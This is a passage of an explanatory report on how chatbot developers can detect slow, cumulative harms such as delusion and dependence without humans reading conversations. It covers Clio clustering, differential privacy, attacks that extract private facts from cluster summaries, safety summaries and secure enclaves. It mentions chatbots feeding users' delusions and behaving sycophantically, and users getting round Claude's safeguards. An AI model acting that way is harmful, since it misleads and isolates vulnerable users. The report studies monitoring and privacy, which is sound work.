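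The share of conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Signs of actualised harm rose in the summer and fell towards the end of the year. The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it unfolded over several months, so the new models alone are unlikely to explain it. Users also rated more conversations about personal subjects, such as relationships and health, over the year, but this can't fully explain the increase because the rates also rose within those subjects.

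A change in which conversations users rate could produce the same rise. Suppose users rate 900 conversations about programming and 100 about personal matters, and 10 of the personal ones are harmful, a rate of 1%. If better models halve the complaints about code, users will rate only 450 programming conversations. The rate rises to 1.8%, although no more people are coming to harm. The rate could also rise within a single subject if users had fewer ordinary mistakes to complain about. The researchers also suggest that people may have become more comfortable telling Claude about their troubles.

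Rated conversations are unusual. In a test of 5,000, the first screening step kept 21.6%, almost three times the 7.35% it kept from ordinary traffic in December. The two samples cover different periods, but the gap is large. Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with potential for disempowerment, and to those where they had adopted a false belief. A developer that relied on satisfaction scores would therefore have mistaken some of the worst conversations for good ones.

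Limited retention prevented the researchers from checking whether the rise was genuine, which they could have done with ordinary conversations from early 2025. Anthropic could have avoided part of the problem by rating a sample every month and keeping only the percentages. But that method tracks only harms the developer has already defined, and a developer needs the old text to look back for a harm it has only just thought of.

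Even so, Clio had existed since 2024, and the rated conversations from June 2025 were available within weeks. Anthropic could have looked for this rise under its existing privacy rules well before it published the result in January 2026.

### Outside researchers in 2026

Anthropic's staff asked most of the questions in these studies. In August 2026, Anthropic published the results of a pilot in which three outside groups asked their own (Anthropic, 2026). Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab studied how people share work with Claude, and Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab studied how people feel while using it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied how much time Claude saves programmers. Each group's study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026.

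The groups wrote the questions, and Anthropic ran them on its own servers. Claude answered each question for every conversation. The researchers received descriptions of the clusters and the number of conversations in each category, but never saw the conversations themselves.

Under the agreements, the groups could publish findings that were inconvenient for Anthropic. The company could review their work only to protect users' privacy and its own confidential information, to remove details that would help people break its rules, and to check accuracy. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), staff altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters in each study, which held between 3.0% and 4.3% of the conversations. They did so where a description explained how users had got round Claude's safeguards, and they told the researchers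 why. Anthropic has also released the data that the groups received, so others can check the groups' conclusions.

These are good terms for publication, but Anthropic chose groups it already knew, paid for the analysis and had the final say over which data to share.

Stanford researchers found that in over half of the conversations, people gave Claude a consequential task, one that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such work for themselves. Oxford's early results are more relevant to cumulative harm. Users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm and to push back when it refused or disagreed. But the Oxford researchers compared behaviour within conversations, so they couldn't tell whether someone who enjoys a warm chatbot comes to depend on it more over time.

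The pilot also exposed a weakness in the method. Anthropic acknowledges that a badly worded question can put conversations into categories that misrepresent them, and that such errors are hard to catch because no one can read the conversations. Its own staff revise their questions over several weeks to deal with this, but the outside groups couldn't because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review.

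They practised instead on WildChat, the public collection of conversations, where they could compare the answers with the text. WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude. Anthropic removed all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected a problem with the wording. Staff had reviewed every cluster description before sharing it, so they could spot results that looked odd. A faulty question that produced believable categories would have been much harder to notice.

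### OpenAI's usage study

OpenAI has also published research on ordinary users in which nobody read the messages. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified messages by topic and found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing together made up nearly 80% of conversations, while self-expression was a relatively small share.

The HBS AI Institute puts the sample size at about 1.1 million and reports that no member of the research team saw the content of users' messages. Software removed personal information before models classified the text. The United Nations University's summary, *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, adds that the researchers ran pre-approved queries in a secure environment. The environment returned results only for groups of at least 100 users.

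Clio builds its clusters from the conversations, whereas this study used a list of topics that the researchers had drawn up. A fixed list makes the counts easier to compare over time, but it also hides new patterns in the old categories. Owen's first question about tide tables would count as seeking information, his question about sleep as practical guidance, and his letter to the hydrographer as writing. All three would fall within the 80% of conversations that look like ordinary use.

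The study was designed to describe what people use ChatGPT for, and it does that well. But the small share for self-expression is not evidence that few users are in trouble, because a person can become deluded while asking only for information and help with writing.

### Blind spots

Because these tools count conversations separately, they can miss a harm that affects a steady number of people. Suppose that every week 1,000 people start the same ten-week decline as Owen, and 1,000 others reach the end of it. In any week, 1,000 people are asking an idle question about patterns in nature, 1,000 are writing to a government scientist, and 1,000 are looking for stories about scientists whom nobody believed. These counts stay the same from week to week. An analyst sees several stable groups with different interests and cannot tell that people are moving from one group to the next, each of them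 getting worse.

Repeating the analysis doesn't help detect cumulative harms unless it links the same users across runs. In Anthropic's pilot, each study drew its own random sample from its own period, and the company says only that it might later support research that follows users over time.

Summaries can also omit the evidence. A summary of Owen's request in week four would accurately describe it as a request for help with a hypothesis, but would leave out the football he had skipped, which was the sign that something was changing. In other conversations, the important remark may be on a different subject from the rest. Anthropic estimates that roughly 10% of conversations on its consumer service span several topics, but Clio assigns each conversation to only one cluster.

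Researchers looking for harm also often find it where there is none. If a question requires an answer for every conversation, Claude will give one even when the conversation doesn't support it. In Anthropic's example, Claude is asked about users' attitudes to running and might answer that someone dislikes it because they asked for book recommendations. If asked how each user overrates their own ideas, Claude would probably find delusions of grandeur in a doctoral student's thesis plan. Anthropic advises researchers to allow "nothing notable" as an answer, or to select relevant conversations with a classifier before clustering them.

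Cluster descriptions exaggerate too. The instructions for naming clusters slightly favour names that clearly describe harmful behaviour, and Claude tends to mention even minor problems. As a result, a cluster in which Claude mostly agreed with users may be labelled as uncritical sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues also noticed summaries that were not entirely faithful to the transcripts, and some that seemed to contradict the ratings.

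Anthropic's published accuracy figures come from questions about the topic of a conversation. The company says that nobody should cite them in support of clusters about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions, which matter most for cumulative harm. It also warns that two runs on the same data produce different clusters, so a cluster that seems to have grown since last month may only have different boundaries. It recommends using classifiers with fixed categories to measure how common something is, and clusters to understand what those categories contain.

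Aggregate analysis can still miss a harm if nobody chooses to look for it. It costs little and exposes few users to human review, so a developer could check every month whether people are becoming more isolated or more certain of strange beliefs, but nobody outside the company can make it do so. Even in the pilot, none of the three groups set out to study delusion or dependence. Outside researchers who want to study them can now register their interest with Anthropic, but the company found the pilot slow and expensive to run and has not yet decided how far to expand it.

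## How privacy guarantees for statistics hide small groups and slow trends

In aggregate analysis, staff see only groups of conversations, but a description or count of a group can still expose one of its members. Developers reduce this risk by dropping small groups and, in some systems, by adding random noise to the counts. Because these protections hide rare patterns, they can also hide a new harm in its early stages, when it appears in few conversations.

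### What leaks from summaries

In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted invented email addresses, phone numbers and other traceable strings in 3,000 artificial conversations. Software clustered the conversations and described each cluster by quoting examples from it. Of the 52 clusters that contained planted strings, 50 had descriptions that exposed at least one. Clio's models paraphrase and are instructed to leave out names, so the result shows the risk of careless design but does not estimate how much Clio leaks.

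Removing personal details doesn't make a chat log anonymous either. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, studied the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which users stated facts such as their age or gender, then used a language model to predict those facts from the rest. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. It relied partly on stereotypes, misclassifying half of the women as men and failing to identify anyone aged 45 or over as being in that age group. These predictions don't identify anyone by name, but they narrow down who a user could be. Most of the clues to country and gender appeared in the first 5% of a history, so a shorter retention period would not remove them.

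In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a copy of Clio that they ran themselves. They mixed artificial medical chats with public conversations and tried to learn each patient's disease from the cluster descriptions. The attacker knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom, and could add conversations to the data. In the most successful test, the attack revealed the disease in 65% of cases and was almost never wrong. An educated guess without the descriptions was right 22% of the time. In another test, Clio's automated privacy check caught none of the 163 clusters that revealed a disease.

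The 65% figure comes from a test with only 1,000 chats and another company's models. With Claude models and 100,000 chats, the attack recovered the disease in 2% of cases, although the attacker knew five symptoms.

Anthropic had privacy researchers at Imperial College London audit the clusters from its 2026 pilot before publication. The researchers spent two weeks trying to identify users and could not. They linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the description echoed the software's own wording. Anthropic doesn't regard this as a breach, since it exposed no person, small group or organisation, but it plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially.

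The auditors worked from finished clusters, so they did not test attacks in which someone plants conversations. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical, partly because it publishes the dates of a study's sample only afterwards. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance. The risk to a typical user is probably tiny, but Anthropic can't prove this for every user.

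### Minimum group sizes

A minimum group size can refer to conversations or people. Mehta published only clusters of at least 25 conversations and used software to blank out anything that looked like a personal detail or a planted string. Leaks fell to zero, which is unsurprising because the software was set up to recognize both. But Mehta notes that 25 conversations may come from fewer than 25 users.

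Whether a privacy minimum counts conversations or users matters for detecting cumulative harm. Twenty users with 60 affected conversations each produce 1,200 conversations, which passes a minimum of 50 conversations but fails a minimum of 50 users. Clio applies both kinds of minimum. Counting users is right for privacy, because twenty people are a small group however much they write, but it removes a few people in serious trouble from the results and keeps a thousand people who each asked one odd question.

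In Mehta's test, the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32. The 22 that disappeared held about 7% of the planted strings, and probably a similar share of the conversations, since Mehta had scattered the strings at random. A minimum cluster size can therefore remove many topics even when it removes little of the data.

The minimum also applies to the sample, so it can remove a group that is large across all of a chatbot's conversations. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 shows a particular delusion. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 10,000 of these daily, but a study of 250,000 conversations, the size of those in Anthropic's pilot, would contain about 25. A minimum of 50 would remove them from the results. A sample of 1.5 million would contain about 150, which would be enough if they all fell into the same cluster.

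A higher minimum cluster size delays the detection of a growing harm. If the number of affected users doubles every two months, raising the minimum from 50 users to 200 delays the first visible cluster by four months.

Even then, readers can sometimes work out a number that the developer withheld. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. The number with high frustration is too small to publish, but readers can subtract to find that it is one.

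### Differential privacy

Differential privacy prevents this kind of subtraction. It is a mathematical guarantee that a published statistic changes little whether or not the data includes any one person. A procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible results:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can affect the probability of any result, and δ (delta) is a very small allowance for failure. If ε is 0.1 and we ignore δ, including Owen's letter to the hydrographer can make a result at most 11% more likely. If ε is 1, it can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely, and if ε is 5, at most 148 times as likely, which guarantees very little.

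To achieve this for a count, software adds a random number, often drawn from a Laplace distribution centered on zero. The scale of this noise is the most that one record can change the count, divided by ε, and its standard deviation is the scale times the square root of 2. If one record can change the count by at most 1 and ε is 1, the standard deviation is about 1.4. The scale is the same for groups of any size, so the noise barely affects a count of 10,000 but can be larger than a count of two.

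Each new statistic from the same data reveals a little more, and the simplest way to track this is to add up the ε values. Knop and Liu (2025), in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, explain that two releases at ε each add up to 2ε. A developer that sets a fixed limit on the total, called the privacy budget, has to divide that budget among everything it publishes from the data.

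The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. If each conversation is a record and ε is 1, removing one conversation can multiply the probability of a result by up to e. Removing all sixty of Owen's conversations can multiply it by up to e^60, a number with 27 digits, so Owen has almost no guaranteed protection across his conversations as a whole. To protect him as a user, the developer has to add enough noise to hide all sixty conversations, or cap how many of them it counts.

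### How much detail Google's systems lose

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, describe Google's differentially private counterpart to Clio.

1. Each conversation becomes an embedding, as in Clio.
2. A differentially private version of k-means sorts the embeddings into clusters.
3. Software adds noise to each cluster's size and skips clusters that fall below a threshold.
4. For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. Software counts the keywords, adds noise and keeps the most common.
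5. A model writes a description from those keywords alone, without seeing any conversation.

The last step doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee because it uses only results that the guarantee already covers. For the same reason, a description can't mention anything that the list has no word for.

The researchers ran Urania on a public collection of chats and checked how many topics from the summaries of a simplified, non-private version of Clio also appeared in Urania's summaries. The table gives the total privacy budget for each test, summed over its parts.

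| Total ε | Share of topics that survived |
|---|---|
| No limit | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the loosest private setting to 300 at the strictest. Liu and colleagues suspect that the private clustering excludes certain kinds of conversation, but they couldn't tell which.

A language model that compared the two sets of summaries preferred the private ones 62–70% of the time, but that is poor evidence that they are useful. When someone asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian, the ordinary label for the conversation was about Russian language support, while the private one was about AI-powered applications and open-source technology. An analyst would learn nothing about Owen from a description that vague.

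With more data, an analysis can meet a strict privacy guarantee and still produce many clusters. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, applied Urania to 2.1 million conversations in which people made or edited images with Gemini. They obtained about 800 clusters with a total ε of at most 0.04. The clusters averaged roughly 2,600 conversations each, and the researchers dropped any with fewer than 50. Among recreational uses, they also kept only clusters that matched trends they had already found in the media, on social networks or in blog posts. That second filter made sense for a study of viral images, but it would remove a pattern that nobody had yet noticed.

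Urania protects single conversations. Liu and colleagues leave the protection of whole users, and the analysis of conversations that keep arriving, as open problems.

Google also applies differential privacy to Recorder, an app that transcribes speech on its Pixel phones. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. Phones encrypt transcripts and upload them to secure hardware that hides the text from Google. A language model there assigns each transcript to a topic. Software then limits how much each upload can contribute to the topic counts, adds noise to the counts and releases only the noisy versions.

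Google's accounts differ on whether the privacy guarantee covers each user or each upload. Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, claim a guarantee of ε = 1 for each user, whereas in the technical paper it applies to each upload. The two are equivalent only if each phone uploads once during the period the guarantee covers. Cheu and colleagues plan to let the system combine several uploads into one unit, such as everything from one user in one week.

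Google's slides for a 2026 conference run by USENIX, a computing association, illustrate what happens to rare topics with the example labels "Reminder", "Business Meeting" and "Alien encounter". The system presumably withholds "Alien encounter", the label that would be most useful to someone looking for delusions.

### Twenty users in a year of statistics

Suppose that over a year, a classifier labels 60 conversations from each of 20 users as showing a growing delusion. To protect each user's full history, the developer counts at most 5 conversations per user in any release and sets a privacy budget of 1 for the year.

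If it publishes one figure at the end of the year, the count before noise is 20 × 5, or 100. Removing one user can change this count by at most 5, so the Laplace noise has a scale of 5 and a standard deviation of about 7, which is small enough for the group to stand out clearly.

If the developer publishes a figure every week, each release gets 1/52 of the budget. The noise scale rises to 5 × 52, or 260, and the standard deviation rises to about 368. The table assumes that each user's conversations are spread evenly over the year.

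| Releases a year | ε for each release | Count before noise | Standard deviation of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 7 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 100 | 28 |
| 12 | 1/12 | 100 | 85 |
| 52 | 1/52 | 23 | 368 |

The weekly figures are too noisy to reveal these 20 users. Even if they all reached the cap in the same week, their count of 100 would be lost in noise of 368. Adding up the year's figures doesn't help, because the total would be 1,200 with noise of about 2,650. Publishing every three months works much better, and weekly statistics are hardly necessary for a harm that takes months to develop, but a pattern could go unreported for up to three months longer.

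The cap also hides how heavily people use the chatbot. Before noise is added, an annual count of 100 could come from 20 users with 60 affected conversations each, 20 users with five each, or 100 users with one each.

Raising the cap to 60 would bring the heavy users' count to 1,200, but with noise of about 85, almost as large as the count for 100 people with one conversation each. Cheu and colleagues explain that a cap that is too low weakens the signal, while one that is too high adds needless noise. Their software targets a cap at the 83rd percentile of contributions. This is a reasonable compromise for estimating totals, but it undercounts the heaviest contributors, who matter most for detecting dependence.

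### Getting the signal back

Adding up ε values overstates the total privacy loss from many releases. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026), another Google system, uses a more exact method called zero-concentrated differential privacy. With this method, bell-curve noise grows with the square root of the number of releases instead of in proportion to it. Applying the paper's formula to the example, with δ at one in a million, reduces the weekly noise from 368 to about 163. That still hides the 20 users, and for quarterly figures, adding up ε values gives less noise.

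A better solution is to measure each user's change before counting anything. Software could compare an account's recent conversations with its older ones and record, yes or no, whether the signs of delusion have increased. Each user then changes the count by at most 1. A count of 20 users would have noise of about 1.4 in an annual release and about 5.7 in each quarterly release. The developer could also sort users into bands, such as 1–5, 6–20 and more than 20 affected conversations. Each person would fall into only one band, so the published figures would again show intensity without any further loss of privacy.

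Google's Recorder system allows each unit of data to be processed separately before the noisy count. If the planned units for whole users covered several months, a developer could use a similar system to measure change, although Cheu and colleagues don't propose this. The developer would still need to link each user's data and keep it long enough.

Because real cases are so rare, false positives would then be a bigger problem than the noise. If the software wrongly marked one in 1,000 of a million unaffected users, about 1,000 false cases would hide the 20 real ones even with no noise.

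Pooling rare categories raises the count without raising the noise. If 20 users believe they have made a secret discovery, 20 that they are prophets, and 20 that someone is watching them, a single category for fixed and unusual beliefs would contain 60 people. Chen and colleagues build broad categories with narrower ones inside them. They divide the budget for finding categories evenly among the questions and levels. With ten questions at three levels, each level of each question gets a thirtieth of the budget, and rare categories can fall below the threshold. To compensate, a model proposes further categories from general knowledge rather than from the data.

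On WildChat, SHIP answered factual questions about the data 12.7 percentage points more accurately than the strongest alternative. It still had difficulty with questions about long sequences of changing topics, and Owen's decline takes that form. Like a classifier, pooling works best for harms that somebody can already describe.

How much these losses delay discovery depends on whether the guarantee protects users from the developer as well as the public. A developer can publish noisy figures while a small safety team works from exact ones. According to Chen and colleagues' comparison, neither Clio nor OpenAI's study of how people use ChatGPT was differentially private. Google's Recorder system is stricter because it withholds the exact counts from Google as well. If a chatbot developer adopted the same design and published weekly figures, its own safety staff couldn't see the 20 users either.

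## Following a user across conversations without a human reader

Noisy statistics would hide those 20 users from a developer's staff, but the chatbot would still be answering each of them. Software can carry information from one conversation with a user to the next and use it to change the chatbot's answers, without any employee reading the text.

### Safety summaries

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes safety summaries, which are short, factual notes that a model trained for safety reasoning writes when a conversation contains signs of a rare and serious danger. ChatGPT uses a note in later conversations only if the note is relevant to a serious safety concern. ChatGPT may then try to calm the situation, refuse to give certain details or suggest something safer.

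Suppose a user writes on Monday that a former colleague deserves to be hurt. On Thursday, in a new conversation, he asks how to find out when someone's shift ends. Someone arranging a lift home might ask the same question, but a note about Monday's message gives ChatGPT a reason to be careful.

OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and says they are not a general memory. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised the company on when to create a note, how much earlier context may be relevant and how long the model should consider it. OpenAI has not said how many days it keeps a note, so outsiders can't tell whether one would last through a user's slow decline.

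The company tested the changes on conversations that imitated high-risk situations and measured how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe reply. The table shows the improvement. The results for tests across several conversations are for GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time.

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations | 39% | 52% |

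OpenAI doesn't give the rates of safe replies before and after. If the 39% is a relative gain, the earlier rate was at most 72%, because a higher one would put the new rate above 100%. If OpenAI meant percentage points, the earlier rate was at most 61%. Either way, ChatGPT had mishandled at least 28% of these self-harm cases, and the same calculation gives at least 34% for harm to others. The cases were deliberately hard, so these figures don't describe ordinary use.

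In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score could mean that two thirds of the notes had a slight flaw and scored 4, or that a sixth were badly wrong and scored 1. A wrong note is worse than a wrong reply, since it can affect several conversations before it expires. In ordinary chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries.

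The summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI mentions biology and cyber safety as possible extensions, and it doesn't appear to have added delusion or dependence since May.

OpenAI's work on delusion and dependence has concentrated on the chatbot's replies. The tests it added in October 2025 check whether a reply breaks the company's policies. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a broader test, developed with more than 80 licensed experts, that also evaluates replies.

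The replies seem to have improved. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* cites research by Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, in which GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to feed apparent delusions or encourage users to rely on it too much. A chatbot like that might have spared Owen some of his ten weeks, but none of these tests measures whether a user is changing.

Adding delusion to the list of dangers would probably not help Owen either. The model writes a note when it finds something worrying in a conversation, and none of his conversations would prompt one. To record how he changed, the model would have had to note in week one that he was having lunch with his sister, which had nothing to do with safety at the time.

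OpenAI could also discover a pattern by counting safety summaries. Without anyone reading them, it could track how many accounts receive one each month and what share of those had received one before. These figures would show whether the same people remain in danger or new people keep replacing them.

### What ChatGPT already remembers

ChatGPT also carries information between conversations to personalise its answers. Futurism's *Was This the Moment That AI Psychosis Began?* recounts that on 10 April 2025 OpenAI announced the chatbot could now refer to all of a user's past conversations. OpenAI was therefore willing to let software use a person's whole history to make the product more useful.

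This kind of linking can go wrong. Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer in Utah, mentioned his divorce while planning a summer trip, and for months afterwards ChatGPT steered unrelated conversations back to his marriage. It could be distressing if a chatbot returned just as often to a suicidal remark. That is a good reason for OpenAI to restrict safety summaries to serious concerns.

Some former users and relatives blame the memory feature for delusions. They told Futurism that the chatbot suddenly felt like a close friend who knew them. Two men whose wives had come to believe in a spiritual world inside ChatGPT compared their experiences and found that both marriages had begun to break down after the April update. Two cases with matching dates don't establish a cause, but the mechanism is plausible because a chatbot that remembers Owen's "result" from yesterday can continue from it today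 as if it were settled.

Memory could also help him, since the history includes the sister and the football team as well as "the result". But the chatbot would have to use that history to notice that something had changed. Most of the models that Peart and colleagues tested responded weakly to scattered signs of distress, even with every earlier message in context.

### Private Safety Processing

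OpenAI designed Private Safety Processing for business customers that don't let it store their text. The software examines related requests together for patterns of misuse. When it finds one, OpenAI receives only a category and a severity. The customer receives the full alert, can investigate it in its own records, and may send OpenAI some of the text if it appeals.

In August 2026 OpenAI was testing the system with early customers and planned to begin releasing it in September. Its developer documentation now lists two versions and refers customers to a technical white paper. Anthropic has planned a similar system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*.

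| Arrangement | Where the text is stored | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | Storage that the customer controls | The customer, but not OpenAI's staff |
| OpenAI: Private Retention with Private Safety Processing | Encrypted logs on OpenAI's systems | No human reviewer, unless the law requires it |
| OpenAI: Safety Retention | OpenAI's systems, if a classifier flags the text | OpenAI's reviewers |
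| Anthropic: Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (planned) | The customer's servers or its cloud provider, for 30 days | The customer, while Anthropic's software scans it |

In the first arrangement, the customer has to store the text so that the software has earlier requests to compare. OpenAI can also move a customer to Private Retention by giving written notice that a model is no longer available with zero data retention.

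In August OpenAI described an option in which customers would control the keys to text on its servers. Enterprise Key Management, a separate OpenAI feature, shows how that can work. OpenAI generates a key that encrypts the data, and the customer's cloud provider holds a master key that protects that key. If the customer withdraws the master key, the stored text becomes unreadable. The current documentation for Private Retention states that the logs are encrypted but doesn't specify who controls the keys.

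*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* points out that a company's software has to decrypt encrypted data to scan it, even if employees can't see it. When the article appeared, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published an independent audit.

Both systems mainly look for cyberattacks. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson gave the example of requests that each look like ordinary research but together suggest that someone is preparing an attack. OpenAI's system doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans, so it would not examine Owen's account.

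It might examine his messages if he used a companion app whose maker had chosen this arrangement. If OpenAI added a category for growing delusion and the software grouped the app's requests by user, the app's maker would receive an alert about Owen and could decide how to help him. OpenAI would receive something like "delusion, moderate" and could count such signals across many apps to tell whether the problem was spreading.

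OpenAI could not use the same signals to discover a harm it had no category for, because its staff couldn't read the cases to find out what they had in common, and each app's maker would see only its own users. Under Private Retention, OpenAI may keep flagged content and a sample of requests for automated review, but flagged content leaves out the ordinary conversations that show how a user behaved before, and a sample of single requests doesn't preserve the sequence of a user's conversations.

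### Following people in research

The study of voice users by OpenAI and MIT followed people for about three months by linking classifier labels, not text, to their accounts. Such a record takes little storage. If 25 classifiers each answered yes, no or unsure about all sixty of Owen's conversations, the 1,500 answers would fit in less than 400 bytes, about the size of a short paragraph of text.

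However, the way the researchers chose heavy users makes change harder to interpret. One day in the top 1,000 was enough to join the group. Some people probably qualified on an unusually talkative day, and their use would tend to fall afterwards even if their lives stayed the same. That fall could look like recovery, or partly hide a real worsening. To avoid this, researchers could choose people by their use in one month and measure change only from the next.

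In 2026, Anthropic used a simpler kind of linking to compare newer users of Claude with longer-standing ones. This requires knowing only how long ago the user in each conversation joined. The comparison can therefore cover long periods of membership without following any individual user over time.

But the people who stay differ from the people who leave. Suppose 1,000 people start using a chatbot, and 100 of them already depend heavily on chatbots. If those 100 stay and half of the others quit within six months, the share of dependent users rises from 10% to 18%, although nobody has become more dependent. The error can also go the other way if relatives persuade the worst-affected users to stop, because the remaining users will then look healthier as a group.

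Comparing users by account age can give a developer reason to look more closely, and labels linked across each user's conversations can then show whether the same people are changing. The OpenAI study came closer to what is needed to detect cumulative harm, but it reported results only for groups. Using its labels to help one user would require software to act on that person's record, and the researchers expected some conversations to be mislabeled.

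### Secure enclaves

In each of these arrangements, users have to trust the company's promise that only software reads their chats. A secure enclave can make the promise easier to check. It is a protected area of a computer's memory that the chip encrypts, so that even an administrator who controls the rest of the machine can't read it. Before sending any private text to the enclave, the user's device checks what will happen to it.

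1. When the software starts, the chip calculates a fingerprint of its code, a number that changes if anyone alters the code.
2. The chip signs the fingerprint with a key that its manufacturer built in.
3. The user's device compares the fingerprint with that of a published version. If they match, the device sends the key that unlocks the chats.
4. The software decrypts the chats inside the enclave and releases only the results that its code allows.

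Engineers call this check remote attestation. Google's Recorder system already uses secure hardware to keep the company from seeing transcripts. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues that such technology gives stronger guarantees than company policy alone and makes them auditable. OpenAI's August description of Private Safety Processing does not mention enclaves.

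Attestation proves which program is running, but that program could still violate users' privacy. If its code copied Owen's letter into the safety signal, the fingerprint would still match, so someone independent has to inspect the code. Users also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and security researchers have extracted secrets from several earlier designs.

Tetali lists appeals and software updates among the unsolved problems, and both matter for slow harms. If the software wrongly classifies a doctoral student as deluded, nobody at the company can check the chats unless the student shares them. When a developer learns of a new kind of delusion, it has to update the classifier, which changes the fingerprint. Someone then has to inspect the new version, and users' devices have to accept it.

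An enclave would work well in Owen's case because software inside it could read all sixty conversations in order and instruct the chatbot, for example, to encourage him to show the work to a sceptical colleague. The software could also release a noisy count of similar users. Explaining an unfamiliar pattern would be harder because it requires a written description, and the attacks on copies of Clio showed that descriptions can reveal facts about the people they cover.

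### Encrypted services and models on a user's own device

In a messaging app with end-to-end encryption, only the people talking have the keys, so the company can't read the text it passes on. A chatbot service can't work in quite the same way, because the model needs the unencrypted message to answer it. The service can come close by running the model inside an enclave. It can also run the model normally and then encrypt the saved history with a key that stays on the user's device.

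If the developer encrypts only the history, its classifiers can still check each message as it arrives, along with any earlier messages the device sends. But the developer can't later search a year of old chats for a harm it has just thought of. If everything happens inside the enclave, the developer may see only the times and sizes of messages. Those might justify suggesting a break, but the developer couldn't learn anything from them about Owen's beliefs.

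When a model runs on the user's own computer, the developer may see nothing. A developer that lets anyone download its model may not know how many people use it. It has to learn about harm from complaints, clinicians, donated transcripts and its own tests. If it discovers that the model reinforces delusions, it can't correct the copies people already have.

Helping one person is still possible, because the device holds the whole history. A program on Owen's computer could compare week ten with week one and show him the result without telling anyone else. It would work only if he installed it and left it on, and a man protecting a secret discovery might do neither.

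Discovering a pattern is possible too, but it takes a great many users. In a method called randomised response, each device checks whether its user shows signs of decline, then flips a virtual coin. On heads, it sends the true answer. On tails, it flips again and sends "yes" for heads or "no" for tails. No single answer reveals much, because any "yes" may be due to the coin.

If a share p of users is affected, the expected share of "yes" answers is p/2 + 1/4, so the developer can estimate p by doubling the observed share and subtracting a half. The method satisfies differential privacy with ε of about 1.1 (ln 3), because a "yes" is three times as likely from an affected user as from an unaffected one.

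The standard deviation of the estimated share of affected users is about 0.87 divided by the square root of the number of devices. Suppose 0.07% of users are affected. Among a million devices, that is 700 people, but the standard deviation is about 870 people, so the developer would learn almost nothing. Among 100 million devices, 70,000 people would be affected and the standard deviation would be about 8,700, so the pattern would be obvious.

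If a trusted system added up the true answers and then added noise once, at an ε of 1, the noise would have a standard deviation of about 1.4 people. Secure hardware could do the adding, so users would not have to send their true answers to the developer. The choice between these two designs could determine whether anyone notices a new and rare harm.

### A private measure of change

A developer could combine parts of these designs to measure whether users are getting worse.

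1. When a conversation ends, a classifier answers a few fixed questions about it, such as whether the user mentioned another person or treated an untested idea as settled.
2. Software stores the dated answers under a random code for the account. It can then delete the text on the usual schedule.
3. Each month the software compares the user's recent answers with the older ones.
4. If they have changed in a worrying way, it gives the chatbot an instruction about how to reply to this user.
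5. It also adds one to a count of such users, and staff see the count only after the software has added noise.

Suppose Owen mentions another person in 10 of his first 30 conversations and in 2 of his last 30, a fall of 27 percentage points. If nothing about him had changed, the difference between the two shares would have a standard deviation of about 10 points, so this fall is 2.6 standard deviations. A fall at least that large would happen by chance in about 0.5% of unchanged users.

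That is strong evidence in a study of one man, but among 900 million users it would produce about 4.4 million false alarms. Requiring a second sign, such as growing certainty, would cut the number to about 22,000 if the two signs were independent. The real number would be much higher because the signs usually aren't independent. For example, someone finishing a thesis may see fewer people and grow surer of an idea in the same month.

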